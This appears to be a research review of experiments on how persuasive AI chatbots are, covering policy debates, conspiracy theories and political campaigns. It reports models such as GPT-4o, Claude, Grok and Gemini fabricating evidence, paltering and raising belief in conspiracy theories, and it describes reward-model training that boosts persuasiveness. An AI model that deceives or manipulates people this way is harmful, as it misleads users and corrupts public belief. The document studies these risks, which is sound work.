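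When the AI was slowed down, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. Listeners' ratings of how strong its arguments were and how much they had learned both dropped by about 12 points, while their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and how well the AI understood them dropped by only six or seven. If the AI had persuaded people mainly through warmth or rapport, the ratings for enjoyment and understanding should probably have fallen the most. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, and the number of claims explained 89% of the differences in their average effects. After they adjusted for the number of claims, the unconstrained AI had no significant advantage over humans.

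The coaching result fits this account surprisingly well. If an extra 1.6 claims was a 54% increase, coaching took the debaters from about three claims per conversation to between four and five. The unconstrained AI made about 37 and did 6.0 points better than the uncoached debaters. Going from 3 to 37 is about 3.6 doublings, so each doubling would be worth roughly 1.7 points. Coaching produced about 0.6 of a doubling, which should have added about one point. The observed gain was about that size, but its interval is so wide that the match could be luck.

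By the same arithmetic, however, the slowed-down AI should have beaten the coached debaters by about two points, because it made more than twice as many claims, but it only tied with them. Perhaps the debaters chose their few claims better, or had some other strength that was too small to offset the unconstrained AI's advantage.

The evidence also leaves open whether the claims themselves cause the persuasion. The researchers assigned limits on speed and length rather than randomly assigning the number of claims, and those limits changed the number of claims along with everything else in the messages. In a direct comparison, the number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of words did, but the two are so closely correlated that their effects are hard to separate. A cleaner experiment would vary the number of claims while keeping length and speed the same.

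Liu and colleagues suggested that Claude beat their paid persuaders because it expressed more conviction. In the 2026 experiments, though, the AI used fewer emphatic words, such as "absolutely" or "totally", than the humans did. It also hedged less, but adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead.

Even if the claims themselves persuade listeners, they could do so in several ways. Each claim might strengthen the case a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular listener. Listeners might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, without weighing any of them. A listener who changes their mind after weighing 37 relevant facts is being reasonable, provided the facts are true, but not one who does so merely because there are so many. A persuader who relied on the number alone would be close to manipulation.

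People were not good at noticing inaccurate claims. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation barely correlated (0.05) with how strongly people felt that their partner had lied or made things up. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion.

### Model size, training, prompts and personal data

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues found that later training can affect a model's persuasiveness more than its size does. If size mattered most, only a few rich companies could have the most persuasive systems. The researchers tested models that ranged over four orders of magnitude in training computation. When they gave models of different sizes the same further training in conversation, a tenfold increase in computation added 1.8 points to their persuasive effect. Among models that companies had trained in their own ways, size had no reliable effect. Two versions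 of GPT-4o, presumably the same size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had changed the later training. That is a larger difference than the gain the researchers predicted from a model with 100 times the computation of the largest then available. OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its training, so outsiders can't know which change was responsible.

The researchers also trained models to persuade. Training a model to imitate 9,000 successful conversations did not reliably make it more persuasive. A second method used a "reward model", which had learned from 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies, and the reward model picked the one with the highest predicted effect. This increased the persuasive effect of openly available models by 2.3 points, but that of commercial models by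 only about 0.6 points. The commercial models' possible replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much.

With the reward model, a small version of Meta's Llama that could run on a laptop became at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Any safeguards against political persuasion in the big companies' products would not affect such a model. The work required tens of thousands of conversations with paid participants, so an amateur could not easily repeat it, but a government or a large campaign could.

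Prompts mattered about as much as this special training. The information prompt produced an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than that instruction, as did deep canvassing, in which the persuader asks about people's own experiences and listens without judgement.

The tiny gain from personal data was an average over three methods: giving models a participant's initial opinion and reasons, training them on conversations that included details such as age and party, and using a reward model that had the same details. No method gained more than one point. Salvi and colleagues had reported that GPT-4 was significantly more persuasive with personal details than without them. In September 2026, they corrected a calculation error (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, *Author Correction*, 2026),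 and the difference was no longer statistically significant (P = 0.07). Their best estimate was still a 48.7% gain in the odds of greater agreement, but the interval ran from −2.9% to 127.6%. The experiment was too small to settle the question, and the 2025 study was far larger.

Both studies used data that an advertiser might have, such as age and politics. A chatbot that had talked with someone every day for a year would have much more information about them, including which arguments had persuaded them before.

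The more persuasive models were also less accurate. An AI fact-checker rated 81% of 466,769 claims as accurate, and its ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers. The later version of GPT-4o was 3.5 points more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower. The information prompt lowered its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The reward model that made open models more persuasive also lowered their accuracy, but by only two percentage points.

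Combining the most effective model, prompt and training gave an estimated effect of 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who had initially disagreed. In these conversations, the AI made an average of 22.5 claims, 30% of which were inaccurate. The inaccurate claims did not necessarily make it more persuasive, since one model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to make up information. A model pushed to produce many facts may run out of true ones or check them less carefully.

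### Where facts matter less

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared seven AI models with political campaign videos of 30 to 60 seconds in experiments with 19,145 participants. The first experiment, in August 2025, covered two American issues. A video arguing that illegal immigrants should qualify for the lower college tuition that states charge their own residents raised the share of people who agreed by 13.5 percentage points, while a conversation with an AI raised it by 20.3. On raising the minimum wage to $15, the AI argued against the increase and moved people 13.6 points towards its position, compared with an estimated 5.9 for a video.

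The second comparison is weaker. A technical fault had replaced the minimum-wage video with a blank page, so the researchers took the video's figure from an earlier experiment and adjusted it for differences between the two groups of participants. In both comparisons, the AI had several minutes and more than 600 words, while each video lasted a minute at most. The comparisons are reasonable for a campaign that has to choose between the two and can get voters to sit through the conversation. But they do not show that the AI would beat a human who had the same time and could answer questions.

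In this experiment and a second one in November 2025, Anthropic's Claude models were generally the most persuasive and xAI's Grok 4 generally the least. The information prompt gave no overall advantage. In the second experiment, it seemed to help Claude Sonnet 4.5, whose effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 percentage points, and Grok 4, whose effect rose from 10.4 to 13.7. But it cut GPT-5's effect from 20.4 to 11.0, and GPT-4.1 had also done worse with it in the first experiment. The estimates for individual models are imprecise, so the gains for Claude and Grok could easily be due to chance, but the losses in two successive GPT models probably aren't.

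Chen and colleagues had another AI model rate the conversations and found almost no link between how prominent sources and numbers were and how much people's views changed. Suggestions for action, such as calling a state representative, had the strongest positive link, and GPT-5 made many of them when it wasn't told to focus on information. The causation may run the other way, since a chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a politician once the person has started to agree. The ratings also measured how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims were made. GPT-5 might have made plenty of claims without that instruction, in which case the instruction only made it duller.

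Facts seem to matter even less for getting people to act. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had AI models ask British adults to use their own names and email addresses to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. In the second of two experiments, the conversations raised signing by 19.7 percentage points. The researchers compared eight strategies. Giving information about the issue, which was among the best strategies for changing opinions, raised signing the least, by 16.2 percentage points. A strategy that let the model combine all the others raised it by 23.7 points. Strategies with gains between these two included helping people plan how they would act, and starting with a small request before making a larger one.

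Across the eight strategies, the effect on opinions did not correlate significantly with the effect on signing. Eight strategies provide only weak evidence, but the first experiment found the same result across 15 combinations of model and prompt. The researchers explain this by arguing that changing minds and mobilising people are different tasks. In their data, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the cause, while signing increased mostly among existing supporters. An AI trying to collect signatures could therefore ignore opponents and concentrate on sympathisers who had not yet acted.

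The later donation experiment fits this only partly. Claude Opus 4.6 also relied on facts there and easily beat the canvassers. But those facts were about what a particular gift would achieve rather than whether child poverty is bad, so they gave a sympathetic person a reason to act.

### Whether this is superhuman persuasion

In text conversations about policy, these AI systems were clearly more persuasive than average people. They also beat the experts who took part, by a margin too large to put down to chance, but only tied with them when limited to human length and speed. The wins still count because speed is a real ability, as it is for a chess program that beats grandmasters. The tie shows that the systems had no mysterious insight into human psychology, since under those limits they argued about as well as a very good debater.

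The experts also may not have been the world's best persuaders. Debaters train to impress judges who know the rules, and canvassers normally work face to face. Nobody tested a successful politician, a preacher or a cult leader. Linch counts relationship-building, mass persuasion and even inventing new religions as persuasive abilities. On this much broader definition, Linch puts current AI somewhere between the median human and the median professional. Linch bases this rough judgement more on the apparent lack of real-world effects than on the experiments, but it is compatible with them, because someone can excel at text debates without having these other abilities.

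None of the systems was close to overpowering. An average shift of 13 points leaves most people on roughly the side where they started, and most of that shift had disappeared within ten months. The experiments show the effect of one conversation, but whether the total effect is superhuman also depends on how many people would agree to such a conversation.

The listeners were paid volunteers who had no history with their partner. An AI might become more persuasive over a longer relationship, as friends and spouses do, but the evidence is mixed. In the experiments by Liu and colleagues, Claude became less persuasive over a ten-question quiz, while human persuaders did not. On average, half of Claude's advice was deliberately wrong, so the quiz-takers had good reason to stop following it.

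The conversations also took place entirely in text, which suits an AI that writes 294 words in a second. In speech, an AI could not deliver facts any faster than a human, because people can only listen so fast. Its advantage might then disappear, as it did when the researchers slowed it down. Being seen and heard might also help human persuaders, but the gain may be small, because recent studies that Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite found that political messages were only slightly more effective in video than in text.

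AI companies have since released more capable models than any in these experiments. The newer models may be more persuasive, but general ability is a poor guide to how much more. In the 2025 study, GPT-4o was more persuasive than models that were probably much larger. In the 2026 contest, much of even the best model's lead came from how quickly it could write, and earlier models could also write quickly.

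The experiments with human experts also dealt with policies, on which reasonable people disagree and both sides can cite many true facts. A conspiracy theory makes a factual claim that is usually false. If the AI wins by supplying many facts, a false theory should be harder for it to argue for, unless it can invent facts without anyone noticing.

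## Whether AI can argue for falsehoods as well as for truths

The truth advantage is the hypothesis that true claims are easier to make persuasive than false ones. If it holds, more persuasive AI should on the whole leave people better informed, because a persuader arguing for the truth would win more often. If it doesn't, an AI system that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory can talk them into it just as well, and its effect on their beliefs depends on who writes its instructions.

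True claims may be easier to argue for, partly because real events leave evidence that fits together. Someone arguing that astronauts landed on the moon can cite the rocks they brought back and the reflectors they left behind, while someone arguing that NASA faked the landing has to explain these away. Each explanation gives the listener something new to doubt. Mercier's work on vigilance also suggests that listeners are better at telling strong arguments from weak ones than people often assume.

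A persuader who ignores the truth has more material to choose from. The true answer to a listener's doubt may be dull, complicated or unknown, while a liar can invent a document that seems to settle it. The listener usually can't check either answer during the conversation. If people respond to whatever sounds like a fact, a language model may argue for falsehoods as persuasively as for truths, or even more persuasively.

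### Talking believers out of conspiracy theories

Hopes that AI would be more persuasive when arguing for the truth grew out of an encouraging result in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo was given each person's description and belief rating, then argued against the theory for three rounds, which took about eight minutes on average. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. All participants knew they were talking to a machine.

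Belief in the theory fell by 16.8 points more among people who argued with the AI than in the control group in one experiment, and by 12.3 points more in another. In the experiment with the larger effect, 27% of the people who had argued with the AI ended up below the midpoint of the belief scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The researchers found no sign that the effect had shrunk two months later. The effect was smaller, at 5.8 points, among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world.

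Many psychologists had thought that people adopt conspiracy theories to satisfy needs, such as the need to feel in control or special, and that counterevidence would therefore be useless. Costello, Pennycook and Rand suspected that the counterevidence had just been too general. Two people who think the government was behind 9/11 may believe it for quite different reasons, and an AI that has read each person's reasons can address them in a way that a leaflet can't.

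Those point estimates come from the original paper, which has since needed a correction. In June 2026 *Science* published Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, which warned that the researchers had applied their screening rules inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data, with 2,044 people in the main analyses instead of the original 2,190. They still report that belief fell by about 20% and that the effect lasted two months. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* adds that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and his students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own. The exact figures may have changed slightly, but the finding looks secure.

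AI persuasion also works on beliefs that seem especially hard to shift. Rand's *AI dialogues reduce belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories and antisemitism* describes an experiment with 1,224 Americans who endorsed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced that belief, and people who had initially disliked Jews came to view them more favourably. This suggests that prejudice alone does not sustain such theories, since facts should then have made little difference.

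What the AI says seems to matter more than whether people know it is an AI. *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found that the conversations also reduced belief when participants thought the AI was a human. *Just the facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2025) varied the conversation in eight ways with 1,297 people, and the effect survived most of the changes. Large amounts of information may work even without a conversation. Earlier attempts to raise Republicans' confidence in American elections with facts had failed, but *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reports a lasting increase after people received a high volume of accurate and balanced information.

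All this evidence comes from persuaders that argued for the accepted account, so they may have succeeded because their claims were true, or merely because the claims were numerous and sounded authoritative. Telling these explanations apart requires an AI that argues both sides.

### The same AI on both sides

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran this test on 3,996 American adults, each unsure about a conspiracy theory they chose themselves. The paper's first version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, had three studies, and the latest adds a fourth with newer models.

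One study used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with its guardrails removed. When the model argued for a conspiracy theory, average belief in it rose by 13.7 points (interval 12.3 to 15.1). When it argued against the theory, belief fell by 12.1 points (interval 10.2 to 14.2). The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The researchers then repeated the experiment with the standard public version of GPT-4o. It promoted conspiracy theories as readily as the unguarded version, although the researchers had expected its guardrails to interfere. It raised belief by 11.9 points when arguing for a theory and lowered it by 12.9 when arguing against.

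These results don't prove that the two effects were exactly equal, but the intervals make a truth advantage of more than about four points unlikely in either study. Because there was no control group, an upward drift of two points could have gone unnoticed. In that case, the unguarded model's true effects would be 11.7 points for the theory and 14.1 against it, a modest truth advantage.

In one conversation, for example, the unguarded model immediately endorsed the chemtrail theory, which holds that aircraft trails contain chemicals the government uses to control people. It cited supposedly classified documents and laboratory findings of barium, aluminium and strontium in air samples. When the participant became worried, the model expressed sympathy and brought up damage to health and wildlife. By the end, the participant was calling on people to stand up to those in power, and their belief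 in the theory had risen from 49 to 99.

Conversions like this were unusual. Only 8% of people moved by 40 points or more when the unguarded model argued for the theory, compared with 16% when it argued against it. Arguing for the theory was more likely to produce a small shift. It seems to have persuaded many people that the theory might have some truth to it, whereas arguing against it persuaded fewer people but led them to reject the theory more completely. The study with newer models found the same pattern.

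Costello and colleagues suggest that true arguments may have an advantage in producing large changes of mind, though not in the average change. This would matter because large shifts are the most likely to affect what people do. But part of the difference could come from the limits of the scale. People who heard arguments against the theory started at 55 on average, and someone who starts at 65 can fall by 40 points but can't rise by more than 35. The researchers also chose this comparison after seeing the data.

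Participants rated the AI more highly when it argued for the conspiracy theory than when it argued against it. In the study with the unguarded model, they rated its arguments for the theory as stronger (4.11 against 3.84 on a five-point scale), said it gave them more new information (6.15 against 5.14 out of 10) and found it more collaborative. Trust in AI rose in both groups, but more among those whom the AI had misled. Participants thought the AI was about equally unbiased in both roles. The standard model produced the same pattern.

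People had picked theories they found partly credible, so an AI that argued for the theory flattered their judgement, while one that argued against it corrected them. Novelty may also have helped the AI that argued for the theory, since most people have heard that aircraft trails are condensed water vapour but few have heard about strontium in air samples. Whatever the reason, the ratings count against the idea that people notice when an AI is misleading them and rate it lower.

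Some people were much easier to persuade than others. Costello and colleagues estimated how much higher each participant's belief in a conspiracy theory would be if the AI argued for it than if the AI argued against it. This gap averaged 17.5 points in the least persuadable quarter of participants and 39.1 in the most persuadable quarter. People who trusted AI were easier to persuade in both directions, whereas frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Education gave slight protection, while age, religiosity and political views made no reliable difference. The gap also varied by theory. It was 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job and 18.3 for the claim of a cover-up at Area 51, an American air force site that some people associate with aliens.

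### What happened after a correction

For ethical reasons, everyone the AI had tried to convince of a conspiracy theory received a correction before leaving. They first read that the AI might have used false or fabricated information. A fresh copy of GPT-4o then read the whole conversation and rebutted each false claim in it.

The correction lowered belief in the conspiracy theory to below its original level, by 5.8 points among people who had talked with the unguarded model and by 3.2 points among those who had talked with the standard model. Evidence can therefore weaken new conspiracy beliefs, at least within minutes of their forming.

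People who heard only arguments against a theory ended up 12 or 13 points below where they started. Those who heard the case for it and then the correction ended up some 6 to 10 points higher than the first group. Perhaps the rebuttals didn't fully undo the effect of the false claims. The comparison is rough, though, because the correction answered particular claims rather than the theory as a whole.

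Few people outside an experiment would get a correction this good. The corrector responded immediately, knew exactly what the AI had told participants, and admitted that they had been misled. A friend trying to help a month after a similar conversation probably wouldn't know which claims to rebut.

### Telling the AI to stick to the truth

A truth constraint instructs an AI to persuade only with accurate information. In a study of 818 people, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to "always use accurate and truthful arguments" whichever side it argued. The effect of arguing for a conspiracy theory fell by about two thirds, while the effect of arguing against it stayed the same. This was the first sign of a clear truth advantage, though it came from the one study the researchers had not preregistered.

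The constraint worked partly because the model didn't really promote the theory in about 15% of the conversations where it was instructed to. In those conversations, it often began presenting accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory, and belief fell by an average of 14.4 points.

In the other 85%, the model did argue for the theory, but with only 64% of the effect it had without the constraint. That is 0.64 × 11.9, or about 7.6 points. Combining the two groups gives

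(0.85 × 7.6) + (0.15 × −14.4) ≈ 4.3 points,

which is roughly a third of the original effect. If the model had always cooperated, the effect would still have dropped from 11.9 points to 7.6. By this arithmetic, weaker arguments account for somewhat more than half of the reduction and the failure to cooperate for the rest. The researchers themselves attribute it largely to non-cooperation. The difference matters because someone who wanted to spread a theory could discard the conversations in which the model changed sides, but could not so easily make accurate arguments stronger.

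Even so, a truthful AI could mislead people by paltering, which means using true statements selectively to create a false impression. A chatbot arguing that the American government carried out the 9/11 attacks could truthfully report that US military planners in 1962 proposed staging attacks to justify an invasion of Cuba. If it left out that the Kennedy administration rejected the plan, a listener might take the proposal as evidence about the 2001 attacks, even though a fact-checker could not mark the chatbot's statement as false.

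Even when the AI was free to lie, much of its persuasive effect seems to have come from paltering, or misleading people with true statements. When the unguarded model argued for a theory, only about a quarter of its supporting claims were false. Costello and colleagues also looked at the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. Without the truth constraint, these conversations still raised belief by about 11 points, close to the overall average, compared with only 5.1 points with the constraint.

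This comparison suggests that the constraint did more than remove false statements, since both sets of conversations were highly accurate but one had twice the effect of the other. The instruction may have led the model to add context, admit uncertainty or mention the other side. The sets were not random samples of all conversations, so other differences between them could also be responsible. But if the instruction did change the arguments in these ways, a rule that only blocked false sentences would achieve much less than an instruction to argue honestly.

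A truth constraint also depends on someone's judgement of what is true, in this case the model's own. *Truthful AI* (2021) says that every mechanism for enforcing truthfulness will make errors, and warns that governments could capture such mechanisms for propaganda or censorship. Conspiracy theories are a hard case because a few turn out to be true. A model that followed the accepted account in 2012 might well have argued against the claim that the NSA was spying on ordinary internet users. This drawback is small as long as nearly all the theories people ask about are false, as they were in this experiment. It would be larger if a government decided which accounts a model must accept.

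### Four newer models

In their last study, Costello and colleagues assigned each of 1,272 people to one of four models that were among the most advanced at the time. The models had their developers' normal guardrails and a prompt that allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Tried to promote the theory when told to | Supporting claims rated false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
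| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

When instructed to argue against the theory, Claude lowered belief by 17.1 points, Grok by 18.5 and Gemini by 25.3. Claude and Grok were slightly better at promoting conspiracy theories than at refuting them, but Gemini was better at refuting them. Arguing for the truth was therefore not consistently more persuasive across the three models.

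Unlike the other three models, GPT-5.2 mostly resisted instructions to argue for the theory. It refused in 16% of cases and argued against the theory in 63%. The people it was supposed to convince ended up believing the theory less. A capable model can therefore resist this kind of misuse without being told to stick to the truth, but the other three models show that greater capability and ordinary guardrails don't guarantee this behaviour. The models' successors may cooperate more or less than they did.

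The table also gives reason to doubt that inventing evidence makes an AI more persuasive. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as those of Grok and Gemini, yet it was at least as persuasive. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, and they differ in many other ways. But the result is consistent with the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, in which telling a model to make up information did not make it more persuasive.

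The three cooperative models moved people further than GPT-4o had, perhaps partly because they wrote about twice as much (around 2,580 words per conversation, compared with 1,250) and their conversations lasted almost ten minutes rather than five or six. One would expect this if persuasion depends on claim density. If so, AI's speed advantage in arguing about policy carries over to false claims, because a model can produce them at least as fast as true ones.

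### Believing and posting

Changing what someone believes may matter little if they keep the belief to themselves. In the study with newer models, participants therefore wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. They didn't publish anything. Costello and colleagues counted participants as likely posters if they rated their chance of sharing above 50 on a scale from 0 to 100.

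When the models argued against the theory, the share of people who would post in favour of it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Arguing for the theory had a much smaller effect. Claude and Grok increased the share who would post in favour by 8.8 and 8.5 points, and Gemini by about four, but all three increases could have been due to chance. In conversations where the models followed their instructions, arguing against a theory shifted posting about three times as much as arguing for it.

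The paper also reports a much larger ratio, with arguing against a theory having 28 times the effect of arguing for it. That figure includes all the conversations in which GPT-5.2 ignored its instructions, so it reflects one model's guardrails as well as people's reluctance to post. The threefold difference is a better guide to what would happen if a model followed instructions to spread a theory.

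This gap in people's willingness to post is the best evidence for a truth advantage that doesn't depend on the AI's own restraint, since the cooperative models changed private beliefs by similar amounts in both directions. Costello and colleagues explain the gap by noting that sharing something false can damage a person's reputation. Someone who now gives the chemtrail theory a 65% chance may not want their colleagues to know. The gap was just as large among people whose own beliefs had not moved towards the AI's position, which suggests that the arguments against a theory made posting feel riskier as well as making the theory seem less likely.

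Another possibility is that the gap is due more to who was in the sample than to whether the AI was arguing for the truth. Participants described themselves as unsure about the theory, but at least 24% must have been willing to post in favour of it at the start, or the share could not have fallen so far. If those who enjoy posting about conspiracy theories were already doing so, an AI arguing for the theory had few people left to recruit, while an AI arguing against it had many to discourage. The gap could therefore shrink or reverse among sceptics, most of whom presumably wouldn't post in favour of a theory to begin with.

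### People and AI steering quiz-takers

None of these studies compared the AI with human persuaders. The most direct comparison so far of humans and AI arguing for false claims is a quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues. Each quiz-taker answered ten two-choice questions, such as trivia and forecasts. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to steer the quiz-taker toward either the right answer or the wrong one. Human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, and quiz-takers earned one for answering correctly.

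| Persuader | Correct when steered to the right answer | Correct when steered to the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (control group) | 70.2% | 70.2% |
| Paid human | 78.0% | 62.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% |

Claude raised people's accuracy by 12.2 percentage points when it argued for the truth and lowered it by 15.1 points when it argued for falsehoods. Human persuaders had a smaller effect, 7.8 points in each direction, so by this measure neither Claude nor the humans were more persuasive when arguing for the truth.

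The comparison changes if each effect is measured as a share of the largest change possible. People working alone got 29.8% of the questions wrong. Honest advice from Claude reduced this by 12.2 points, removing about 41% of the errors. Dishonest advice lowered the share of correct answers by 15.1 points from 70.2%, removing about 22% of them. Human persuaders removed 26% of the errors with honest advice and 11% of the correct answers with dishonest advice. By this measure, honest advice was about twice as effective as dishonest advice for both Claude and humans. Both measures have limits, since the change in points ignores that people can't get more than 100% right, and the share of the possible change treats answers people knew for certain as if a persuader could have changed them.

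Claude's lead over humans in persuading people was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Claude got people to choose wrong answers 45.7% of the time, compared with 35.4% for humans. For right answers, the figures were 88.6% and 85.1%. Humans who argued for the right answer already succeeded so often that Claude could not have beaten them by much, so its larger lead for wrong answers doesn't show that AI is particularly good at deception.

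In a follow-up experiment, Liu and colleagues replaced the forecasts with questions about finance and conspiracy theories, and used DeepSeek v3, a Chinese model. Across all the questions, honest advice raised accuracy by 8.3 percentage points and dishonest advice lowered it by 17.5 points. The experiment had no human persuaders, so the researchers could compare DeepSeek only with the humans from the first experiment, and only on the types of question used in both, which excluded conspiracy theories. On the shared types, DeepSeek was better than humans at promoting wrong answers but not reliably better at promoting right ones.

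These persuaders were all ordinary people rather than experts. Quiz questions also differ from conspiracy theories in that few people care about the answers, and believing a wrong answer doesn't require thinking that anyone is covering up the right one.

### Whether invented facts would discredit the AI

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford draws a hopeful conclusion from the finding that AI persuades mainly with facts. If models have to rely on facts, they can only persuade people of what someone could reasonably claim. Stafford considers the objection that people will invent facts when they can't find any, or corrupt the institutions that produce them, until facts lose their value. Stafford replies that "some corruption isn't complete corruption", and that if invented facts poison the models, people will trust the models less and the invented facts will become less persuasive.

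This reply assumes that people will find out. The experiments with political issues showed that people are poor at noticing inaccurate claims during a conversation. In the conspiracy experiments, participants even trusted AI more after it had misled them. Friendly conversation may make the problem worse. McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, reports a study by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar in which a more conversational chatbot made users less wary, even when its information was "ridiculously wrong". Giving people a way to verify the information restored some of their scepticism.

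The quiz experiment provides better support for Stafford, because people who caught Claude misleading them started to discount what it told them. Claude became less persuasive over the ten questions mostly when it argued for wrong answers. In those cases, the rate at which people followed it fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question. The drop was especially large after a quiz-taker had stayed at least 80% confident in the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one. People followed Claude 72.6% of the time before such an experience and 60.5% afterward. The same experience with a human persuader made almost no difference.

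They could catch it, however, because they already knew some of the answers. Someone who knows the capital of Australia can use that question to test the AI before trusting it on the next one, but hardly anyone knows how much strontium a normal air sample contains. People get no such test if they talk with an AI about one conspiracy theory for ten minutes, or if their AI is honest about everything else. An assistant that gave good advice on cooking and tax for a year, and misled its user only about vaccines, would keep most of its credibility.

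Stafford may still be right in the long run about AI systems that mislead people often and on many subjects, because journalists and researchers would test them and users would share what they noticed. This scrutiny would protect people much less against paltering, which misleads with true statements and so leaves no false ones to expose. The limit set by what someone could reasonably claim is also looser than it sounds if a selection of accurate facts can raise belief in a mostly false set of theories by five to eleven points.

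### What nobody has tested

Nobody has compared an AI with expert humans at promoting conspiracy theories. The debaters and canvassers who lost to AI were arguing about policy. Any claim that AI outperforms even average people at this task is therefore an inference, though a plausible one, since the average person would struggle to produce dozens of claims about chemtrails in ten minutes. The experts at this task would be committed conspiracy theorists rather than debating champions. Costello, Pennycook and Rand note that such people often have long lists of evidence, much of it wrong or misread, that leave sceptics outmatched in an argument. Someone who has spent twenty years on the Kennedy assassination can argue from memory and believes what he is saying.

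The 2024 experiments showed that an AI can weaken firm belief in a conspiracy theory, but no matching experiment has tested whether an AI can persuade people who firmly reject one. A truth advantage might well appear among these sceptics, because they have often heard the standard arguments for a theory and the rebuttals, and would have to give up far more of what they believe to accept it.

Sceptics might also dismiss the AI rather than its arguments, as some believers already do. Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026), in *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, read the public transcripts of the 2024 study and found that the people most invested in a theory often resisted. Some treated the chatbot as naive, and one told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." A sceptic could just as easily decide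 that a chatbot promoting the flat earth was broken. Wardle and colleagues argue that comparing average belief before and after a conversation misses such reactions, which depend on what people think the AI is and whose side they think it is on.

It is unknown how long AI-induced conspiracy beliefs last, because the researchers corrected them within minutes. The conspiracy beliefs that GPT-4 Turbo weakened in 2024 stayed weaker for two months, but new false beliefs might not last as long. Newspapers, encyclopedias and most acquaintances will support someone who has given up a conspiracy theory but contradict someone who has just adopted one, unless that person seeks out other believers.

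## From single conversations to public opinion

A persuader can change the mind of everyone it talks to and still leave public opinion where it was, because most people never talk to it. How far a population moves depends on how many people the persuader reaches, how many of them engage, how much each contact changes them, how long the change lasts, and what opponents do in the meantime. The first four factors multiply, so a low value for any one of them keeps the total low:

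average shift = share reached × share of those who engage × effect per conversation × share of the effect that lasts.

Whatever opponents achieve in the other direction then comes off the total.

In experiments by Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, a persuasive conversation with an AI system moved people by 12.9 points at first and 1.9 points about ten months later. Suppose a campaign invites everyone in a country of 10 million to have such a conversation, and 1% accept. Or suppose half the population uses the same AI assistant, and it has this conversation with each of them.

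| | Campaign that 1% talk to | Assistant that half the population uses |
|---|---|---|
| People who have the conversation | 100,000 | 5 million |
| Average shift in the population at first | 0.13 points | 6.45 points |
| Average shift after ten months | 0.02 points | 0.95 points |

A poll would easily detect a shift of 6.45 points but not one of 0.13. The effects in this example come from paid British volunteers discussing policy questions, so they are only a proxy for the effects of arguing for a conspiracy theory. Newer models moved unsure people further when promoting conspiracy theories, by up to 23 points, but nobody knows how much of that shift would have lasted. Most people also already have a view on a given theory, and those who firmly reject it may hardly move.

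### Getting people to talk

Researchers usually pay people to talk with chatbots in experiments, which skips the hardest step for a real campaign, getting people to start the conversation. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, tested that step separately. They first found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet was about as persuasive as a three-minute video of a teacher arguing for lower college tuition for illegal immigrants. Both raised support by about 13 percentage points at first and about 5 points a month later. They then bought advertisements on Meta's platforms inviting people to talk with a chatbot.

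The first advertisement cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations. The second offered people $1 to take part. It reached 8,253 people, and 73 of them (about 0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. The 1% in the example above is therefore realistic for a campaign that pays people a little. At the same rate, showing the advertisement to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 new supporters, or 0.04% of the people who saw it. A political group might do worse, because people respond more readily to invitations from a university.

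Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one person would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with video advertisements. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in the real world as in the experiment, while the videos would keep only 1% of their effect, the lowest guess among 12 experts they surveyed. With the median guess of 14%, the videos would cost about $7 per person. The researchers chose the low figure to avoid overrating the videos, and they acknowledge that they may have overrated the chatbot. Their estimates are therefore poor evidence that chatbots are cheaper.

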